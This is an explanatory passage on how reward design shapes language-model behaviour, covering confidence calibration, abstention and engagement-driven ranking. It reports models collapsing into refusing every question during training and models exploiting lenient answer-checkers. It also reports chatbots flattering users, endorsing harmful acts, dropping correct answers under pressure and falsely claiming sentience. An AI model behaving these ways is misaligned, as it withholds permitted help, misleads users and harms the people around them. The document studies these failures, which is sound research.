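With $\lambda$ at 1, a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both simply answer, and the reader can't tell the difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, make the model state its confidence $c$ along with its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

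where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81, while one given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

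The last term can only reduce the reward, and it disappears when $c = p$. So the model does best by stating the true probability, which is what makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. An honest report earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. Suppose it thinks one answer is 60% likely to be correct and another 30%. Giving the first with an honest probability earns 0.36 on average, and giving the second earns 0.09. Claiming to be certain of the first would earn only 0.20.

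Under other proper scoring rules, a model can sometimes earn more by deliberately answering wrongly. The logarithmic score, which adds $\log c$ for a right answer given with confidence $c$ and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, also makes honest confidence reports best for any given answer. But when this score is added to the point for correctness, an answer with an honest 50% confidence earns −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that models cannot gain this way if the scoring rule is bounded, as the Brier score is, and the point for correctness carries enough weight.

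"Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty" compares ordinary training on correctness with RLCR, which also rewards a model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. Each method was used to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that needed facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence. Ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measured after grouping answers by confidence. RLCR left a gap of 3 points, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% for ordinary training).

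A model that attached "62% sure" to every answer would have almost no gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but readers couldn't use that confidence to decide which answers to trust. So it also matters how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. With RLCR, this happened 69% of the time, while the ordinary model did no better than chance.

On six other sets of questions, RLCR's gap was 21 points, much smaller than the 40 points before any training or the 46 points after ordinary training. Rewarding correctness alone had therefore made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar material. Even with RLCR, a reader who took the stated confidence at face value would still often go wrong.

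### When the model stops answering

A penalty for errors can make a model too reluctant to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward $a$, which they varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$.

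| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer only if more than | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: "I don't know" | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% sure | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% sure | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% sure | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

In the top row, neither model abstained. Abstaining offered no advantage there, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Further down the table, the larger model abstained gradually more often, while IBM's smaller Granite model went from always answering to never answering. Granite's change is large, but small differences in the table mean little because the test had only about 100 questions.

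*KARL* traces the collapse to the early stages of training. At that point, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and refusals, and the refusals always score higher. Refusals therefore become more common before the model has learned to find right answers more often. Once a group contains only refusals, the model learns nothing more from that question. In one of the paper's runs, the three-way reward led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse everything.

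Gao and colleagues avoid this by training in two stages. In the first, half the questions reward only right answers, so the model keeps attempting answers. On the other half, "I don't know" gets a reward of 1 if every other attempt in the group was wrong and −1 if any was right. In the second stage, all the questions use this adaptive rule. The first stage needs both rules because a model that starts with rewards for right answers alone stops saying "I don't know", so the second stage has no such responses to reward.

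With the two-stage method, Llama answered 42.7% of the search-engine questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the ordinary three-way reward. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalised. The two-stage model scores higher if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, but lower if it cancels three. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two-stage model scores lower even if each wrong answer cancels only one right answer, because it got 14.4 percentage points more right and 19.1 points more wrong. *KARL* ranks the two-stage model first on a composite reliability score that also penalises excessive refusals.

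### Why the safety rope goes slack

The KL penalty, which charges a model for straying from its starting behaviour, ought to prevent such a collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it doesn't. Let $s = \sigma(v)$ be the probability that the model attempts a question, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. The reward and the KL penalty change $v$ in proportion to

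$$\underbrace{s(1-s)\big[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda\big]}_{\text{reward}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-\beta\, s(1-s)(v-v_0)}_{\text{KL penalty}}$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Both contain the factor $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when the model attempts half its questions and about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. The pull back towards the starting model therefore fades just when the model needs it.

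If every question had its own separate $v$, the model would learn to attempt the easy ones and skip the hard ones. In a real model, all questions share the same parameters, so learning to skip hard questions also makes the model more likely to skip easy ones. Che and colleagues show that collapse into refusing every question also requires that answering them all would lose points on average. The model can then raise its score to zero by refusing everything, which looks like steady progress on a training chart.

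Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 easy questions, the typical probability that the model would attempt an answer fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94 to 97% right. In a comparison run, the researchers removed the reward for the hard questions only, and the model kept attempting the easy ones. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast, but started again after about 6,000 steps.

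Their fix is to remove the option to abstain during training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence, which is trained with a Brier score, and the product then withholds low-confidence answers. The reward is the same as RLCR's, except that a correct answer earns twice as many points. Under RLCR, a model that has probability $p$ of being correct and reports it honestly has an expected reward of $p^2$. This is almost flat near zero, so improving from 1% to 2% on a very hard question adds only 0.0003. Doubling the points for correctness makes the expected reward $p + p^2$, and the same improvement adds 0.0103. With this reward, the share of questions that the small model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

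Che and colleagues used short questions in mixtures they chose to meet the conditions for collapse. They also read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so the repair still needs a test in which the model tells the user how sure it is. Not every three-way reward leads to collapse. TruthRL avoided it, perhaps because its retrieved documents made answering worthwhile. Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong with these documents even before training.

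### Adjusting the penalty

The three-way reward penalises hesitant and confident errors equally. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) instead makes the penalty grow with the model's confidence $c$, measured as the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. A wrong answer receives $-1 - 0.5c^2$, which is −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%. The reward for "I don't know" depends on the other attempts at the same question. With three other attempts, it is about 0.44 if all of them failed and about −0.44 if all succeeded.

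When the Llama model answered rather than abstained, it was right 68.7% of the time across three sets of questions, compared with 64.6% under TruthRL. Part of this gain came from answering fewer questions. On one set, the published scores imply that the model attempted about 39% of questions instead of 53%, and its score for right answers minus wrong ones hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B improved on both measures. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 30.8% smaller than before training, but it still ranged from 13 to 35 points. The model never states this kind of confidence, so users don't see it.

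Another approach lets the user set the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) put a confidence target such as 75% in the prompt and use the matching penalty. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target. He, He and colleagues attribute this to the step that divides each score by its group's standard deviation. In a group of sixteen responses with four wrong answers and twelve refusals, each wrong answer ends up with −1.7 and each refusal with +0.6 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

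They dropped that division. High targets then produced penalties large enough to make training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high targets. Multiplying the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and refusals by the same number does not change the threshold. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from refusing about 19% of questions to refusing 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%.

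That is still short of 90%. The method did worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, where even the larger 30-billion-parameter model could correctly answer only about 8% of the questions. Across targets from 0 to 90%, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by an average of 37 points, almost the same as with ordinary training. The model refused more often, but it couldn't distinguish right from wrong among the few answers it still gave, so the reward couldn't teach it to withhold the wrong ones.

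### How well do leading models abstain?

These experiments used small open models, which have had much less training than the leading commercial models. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested more than 36 leading models on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of the models scored below zero, which means they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Those models are now at least a year old, and their successors may well do better.

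Model size doesn't seem to determine how well a model recognises what it doesn't know. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a variant of the TruthRL method that encourages abstention more when other attempts at the same question fail. On questions whose answers nobody knows, it was better at abstaining than three commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The commercial models knew far more, which showed on questions about recent events. Knowing a lot and recognising what one doesn't know are evidently different skills, and accuracy rewards directly reinforce only the first.

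### Where the answer key runs out

All these methods need a way to check answers, and most of what people ask has no agreed correct answer. Rewarding correct answers gives no direct protection against bad advice when a parent asks how to talk to a teenager or a manager asks whether a plan is sound. Forecasts are a partial exception, because they can eventually be checked against events.

A checker can also be wrong, and training will then reward its mistakes. Suppose it passes one wrong answer in five. An answer with a 40% chance of being right then has a 52% chance of earning the point, so with the penalty $\lambda$ set to 1, the model scores better on average by giving that answer than by abstaining. The penalty was meant to discourage any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, but the checker's errors lower that threshold to 37.5%. If a confident tone fools the checker more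 often, training also rewards the model for sounding confident.

Researchers do use judges this unreliable. *TIAR* used the open model Llama-3.1-8B both to award the training rewards and to mark the final test. The test's designers had found that their judge matched human markers 82.3% of the time. When the same model does both jobs, a wrong answer it accepts in training will probably pass the final test too, and the error will look like progress. An exact comparison with the answer key can't be swayed by persuasive wording, but it marks a right answer wrong if the wording differs from the key's.

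The answer key also covers only the final answer. A model that names the right author of a novel and then invents a publication date, a prize and a quotation gets full marks if only the name is graded. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a longer reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, but add that the number of errors should matter too. The all-or-nothing rule is severe, since a biography with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes.

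Splitting the reply into separate claims and scoring each one would be fairer. The scoring formula then determines how much the model writes. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the safest biography consists of the one fact the model is surest of. If it is the number of true claims, the model should add everything it can think of, because false claims carry no penalty. The three-way reward, applied to each claim, avoids both problems. With $\lambda$ at 3, the model should include a claim it is 90% sure of, which adds 0.6 on average, and leave out one it is 60% sure of, which would subtract 0.6. But scoring every claim the same way gives a person's middle name as much weight as whether they were convicted of a crime. It also requires a reliable way to check every claim, and it would miss a reply that misleads by leaving something out.

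## Do people prefer an agreeable model to an accurate one?

Developers depend heavily on what users like for questions that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as whether someone should apologise to their sister. In experiments, people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Most of these experiments compared agreement with disapproval, not with accuracy, so it is less clear whether people would choose an agreeable falsehood over a correction.

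### Forty-nine per cent or 49 points?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human advice-givers. The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. According to the paper's summary, the models did so "49% more often than humans", and news reports repeated this as a percentage.

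The 49% figure is a gap in percentage points. An earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts. Among replies that took a clear position, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 points. The models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also reports the difference in percentage points, based on the paper's chart, although its opening summary repeats the 49%.

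These rates leave out most of the replies, because most took no clear position. The preprint's counts give a fuller picture.

| Who replied | Endorsed the action | Disapproved | No clear position | Endorsed, among clear positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
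| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |

Across all replies, the gap in endorsement shrinks to 13 points. The relative difference is larger for disapproval, which people expressed about six times as often as the models did. Some replies in the third column probably also count as support, since helping with a plan without comment tacitly accepts it, but human labellers couldn't reliably tell these replies from neutral ones.

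The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post said they were, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. When one poster had hung rubbish bags on a tree because the park had no bins, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The third test used statements describing deception, illegality and other harmful acts, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

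Reddit's top comment is an odd standard of accuracy because it is the one other readers liked most. It therefore also reflects approval, though from people with no stake in the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead. A model that sides with the poster might also just be more lenient than Reddit users.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed that objection by giving models both sides of the same quarrel. They took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards, however lenient or strict, should not clear both people when one wronged the other. In 48% of the pairs, the models told both people they were not in the wrong. The researchers had picked quarrels in which Reddit users blamed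 one side, although some may still have been nobody's fault.

*ELEPHANT* also counts gentler behaviour as sycophancy. When asked for advice, the models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people. Some of this is ordinary politeness, and reassuring a lonely new mother isn't an error, so the figures are better read as describing the models' manner than as an error rate.

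### Have newer models improved?

The models in both studies are now more than a year old. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean overview of the research, describes an August 2026 preprint that tested 17 models on everyday advice. When the user revealed a preference, models abandoned their first position between 5% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. More capable models tended to do so less often. Lee also cites Anthropic's December 2025 statement that its newer models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the previous generation. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because an 80% cut could be a drop from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

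Models show a similar weakness on factual questions. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test in which researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection, according to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026). The UNESCO report gives no results by model for this experiment, so Illingworth tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave in, and it stopped correcting a false claim when Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are far too few to rank them, but the gap between this result and UNESCO's suggests that the choice of model and questions matters a lot.

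### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how such support affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes in which other users had blamed the poster. In one dispute, the poster had shared news of a pregnancy at a Christmas gathering three weeks after the hostess had miscarried. Participants then read a reply that either supported or blamed them. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to support or to blame them. The table shows how the supportive version changed people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the blaming version.

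| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people had experienced the conflict themselves, presumably because they already had a view of it. Half of the participants who had received support apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with three quarters of those who had received blame.

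People nevertheless preferred the supportive version, though not overwhelmingly. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it slightly more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live chat, they rated its quality 0.46 points higher, which implies that the version that blamed people still averaged about 5 out of 7.

Two simple remedies didn't work. A cold, machine-like tone left people just as convinced that they were right. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the reply swayed them just as much.

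The live chat is weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems. The researchers told the blaming version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They had also chosen conflicts in which either person might have a case. Neither version was designed to be accurate, and some of the blame was probably as undeserved as the praise. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much of the difference came from support raising people's confidence and how much from blame lowering it. The imagined disputes are a better test of accuracy because the blaming reply there matched the crowd's verdict, but those participants had nothing at stake.

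Participants don't seem to have noticed that the chatbot had taken a side in advance. About 7% of those it supported and 8% of those it blamed spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased. Fewer than one in ten of the supportive version's replies mentioned the other person's point of view, an omission that is easy to miss when a reply sounds fair.

### An ordinary chatbot for comparison

Braden Hall and William Hart published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, which Lee (2026) summarises in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions, which provided the missing comparison.

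People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect on enjoyment and engagement with the problem as the validating one, so the default product was already close to the agreeable version.

This study also doesn't measure accuracy. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write at length because the chatbot has annoyed them. But the study does show that people's preference depends on what a company asks them. They favour validation when asked whether they enjoyed the conversation and challenge when asked whether they learned anything, even when they answer both questions straight after the same conversation.

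In political conversations, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

### Does warmth cause errors?

Users also tend to like friendliness, and a company might reasonably train for it without wanting the model to agree more. In a 2025 preprint, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether the two can be separated. They fine-tuned five models to sound warmer while keeping the content of the replies the same, then asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The models' error rates, which had ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was about 11 points when the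 user's message contained a false belief.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the team also trained some of the models in the same way to sound cold. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. As PsyPost reports, this suggests that the loss came from warmth and not from the extra training. The training did not reward agreement, but comfort and agreement often occur together in human writing, so a model that learns to produce more of one may well produce more of the other.

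The lesson, Ibrahim told PsyPost, is that a warm answer is no more likely to be right, not that warmth is bad. Warmth can even make disagreement easier. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views. Chatbots that used active listening and acknowledged the other side left people less hostile to opponents and more willing to talk to them again, whether the opponent was a person or an AI. These chatbots were friendly without agreeing, so the link that Ibrahim's team found is avoidable, though avoiding it may take deliberate effort.

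### Thirty places on a leaderboard

LM Arena, the public voting site, ranks models by users' preferences, and companies advertise their rankings. In April 2025 Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The version Meta had entered, which it described in small print as optimised for conversationality, gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules.

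Both versions came from the same underlying model, so the 30-place gap between them reflects differences in the last stages of training. The gap doesn't show that the entered version was less accurate. Voters may have liked its explanations as well as its emojis, and outsiders couldn't test its accuracy themselves because they couldn't download it.

The site had already been trying to separate style from substance. Its scores come from the Bradley-Terry formula, to which it added a term for style:

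$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ measures features such as an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters give them. Suppose one chatbot beats an equally good rival 60% of the time only because its answers are longer. The plain formula would give it a lead of 0.4. The extra term removes that lead by adjusting for the effect of length, which is estimated from votes on other pairs of answers.

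With this correction, Meta's experimental version dropped from second place to fifth, so most of its advantage over the released version came from something the correction didn't capture. A correction can only remove the effects of features that someone has chosen to measure, and it also removes credit that longer answers earned by being more complete. It doesn't account for whether an answer is true. Voters who know the subject can mark down an answer for its errors, but other voters can only judge how it reads.

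### Romance and long conversations

Attention signals raise a related problem, because the longest conversations aren't always the ones that serve people best. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled each message with up to 28 codes, and its labels agreed with the researchers' nearly as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another.

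More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after a message expressing romantic interest, and claims of sentience were more common in long conversations.

This is only a correlation. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could encourage excessive use or result from it, since someone who is already deeply attached will both talk for longer and be more likely to bring up love. The sample also can't show how common the pattern is, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. But a reward model that predicts further messages learns from correlations, so it could score a declaration of love highly even if the declaration had no effect on how long people kept talking.

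### Asking again later

A company could try to avoid this by asking people for their opinion later, once they know how things turned out. Both Cheng's team and Hall and Hart instead measured preferences straight after a single session. The willingness to make amends was only a stated intention, and neither team checked whether participants went on to apologise or were glad of the advice a month later.

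The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was undermining people's judgment. The Decoder reports that users initially rated even the problematic conversations positively. According to Anthropic, ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on the advice and regretted it. But users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it kept rating the conversations highly.

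Delaying the rating therefore helps only if people discover the error. Suppose that 80% of people approve of an agreeable wrong answer, 70% approve of a correction, and anyone who discovers the error withdraws their approval. If a share $q$ of them find out, approval of the wrong answer falls to $0.8(1-q)$, which is lower than approval of the correction once $q$ exceeds 12.5%, or one person in eight. A failed flight booking is likely to pass that threshold, because nearly every traveller finds out at the airport. The parent who thinks that summer comes from being closer to the Sun may never find out, in which case a rating collected a year later would be as favourable as one collected on the day.

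It is even harder to learn the truth in a quarrel, because someone who doesn't apologise may lose a friend and conclude that the chatbot was right to call the friend unreasonable.

### Is it paternalistic to disagree?

A developer who trains a model to withhold support that people want is overriding their wishes for their own good, and there is a decent case against doing that. Adults often choose to complain to a friend who will listen rather than one who will lecture. An expert interviewed in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says validation can help people accept their experiences, though it becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behaviour. Lee says someone in an abusive relationship may need to hear that the abuse is not their fault. A chatbot that challenged everyone would fail that person, and the developer's idea of sound judgment may be no better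 than the user's.

People's choices deserve less deference when they don't know what they are choosing. The participants in the live chat had asked for a view of their situation, not for a chatbot that was sure to take their side, and some of them thought the view they got was objective. A chatbot can respect the choice of someone who says "I just want to vent", but someone who asks "Was I wrong?" has asked for a judgment, and an honest one gives them what they asked for. On this view, flattery is more paternalistic than honesty because it assumes that people can't cope with the answer.

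An agreeable model can also harm people other than its user. The sister who never gets an apology had no say in which chatbot her brother used. Lee cites a Korean survey of 1,019 recent AI users, 44% of whom had used AI for mental health or counselling. About 18% of that group said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show that the advice was sycophantic or bad, but it does mean users' preferences about tone can affect their partners and employers too.

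One compromise, which wouldn't be hard to build, is to let users choose how much a chatbot challenges them. Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Lee reports that a simple instruction not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. The researchers haven't tested the instruction with real patients, and it might do little when a user describes an everyday quarrel.

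But a setting doesn't solve the problem, because most people never change the default and somebody still has to choose it. Companies have commercial reasons to choose the agreeable one. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said that developers had deliberately trained chatbots to flatter after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. Those users could easily register their disapproval, but the people they might have treated better after an honest answer weren't in the conversation and couldn't rate it.

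## How close is the parallel with social media ranked for engagement?

Social media companies faced a similar choice a decade before ChatGPT. They built feeds by predicting what each person would click on, watch or reply to, and critics of flattering chatbots often cite the results as a warning. The warning is partly sound, because people's clicks and replies turned out to be a poor guide to what they said they wanted, but it is much less clear whether feeds changed anyone's politics. A chatbot also writes privately for one person, which removes some of the dangers of a feed and adds others.

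### How ranking works

A platform has far more posts than any user could read. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_k w_k\, P_k(x)$$

Here $P_k(x)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$ on post $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that action. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten actions, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

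People at the company choose the weights, and their choice can reverse the order of the posts. From 2018, Facebook scored posts with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. The example below uses invented probabilities and leaves out Facebook's adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

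| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score if all actions count as 1 | Score with Facebook's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Quarrel about race | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.12 | 1.15 |

The photo ranks first when the weights are equal, but under Facebook's points the quarrel scores more than twice as high as the photo, because a furious comment counts as much as a kind one. The formula doesn't include whether a post is true.

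### YouTube's three signals

YouTube has replaced or supplemented its main recommendation signal several times, usually because the old one counted something viewers didn't value. The company describes this history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Clicks were the first such signal. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising titles and find only fans talking in their bedrooms, but every click counted as a success. YouTube added watch time in 2012 and accepted an immediate 20% fall in views.

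Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube began surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in the surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. That model does much the same job as the reward model used to train a chatbot.

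Even viewer satisfaction wasn't a good enough measure for news and science videos. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For such topics, it pays people to judge whether a video is authoritative or misleading, consults doctors on medical claims, and trains its system to match their judgments. After it began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching those recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to.

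This is the company's own account, and an undated YouTube guide still lists the older signals, click-through rate and average viewing time, alongside surveys. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of well-being. But YouTube's experience suggests that a company can give up some engagement without ruining its business. YouTube reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style videos.

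### Facebook's thirty-point comment

Facebook also meant its points system to be an improvement. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to worse well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal documents, the company had a second motive. Comments, likes and original posts had been declining, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

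By the company's measures, the change mostly worked. Time spent fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users generally improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were outperforming everything else. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it.

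Writers then adapted to the new reward. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties elsewhere described similar pressure. Publishers and parties had reasons to blame the algorithm for their own choices, and a Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. But Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the weight on reshared posts was amplifying angry voices.

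Facebook was slow to revise its ranking formula. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports that emoji reactions, including the angry face, had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. Facebook did not cut the angry face's weight to zero until September 2020. Earlier that year, it had stopped boosting posts about politics and health for being likely to spread through long chains of shares, after tests showed that removing the boost reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but, according to an internal memo, not to launch it if it substantially lowered the new engagement measure. That measure had begun as a stand-in for well-being, but a little over two years later Facebook was protecting it despite evidence that it was a poor stand-in.

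### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Internal memos can't separate the effect of an algorithm from the tastes of its users, who choose whom to follow. Milli and colleagues tried to do that in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

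| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, as the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
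| Wish to see more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But people valued the tweets it selected barely more than those in a plain list of recent tweets, and they valued the political tweets it selected less than those in the plain list.

Milli and colleagues then ranked about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. Readers still preferred their own side when asked what they wanted to see, though the small pool may exaggerate this, since it probably contained few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without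 hostility, attacks fell sharply and readers didn't see more of their own side.

### Two selves and a bowl of chips

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform can make its users worse off even if its only goal is to please them. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it hoped the host would take it away.

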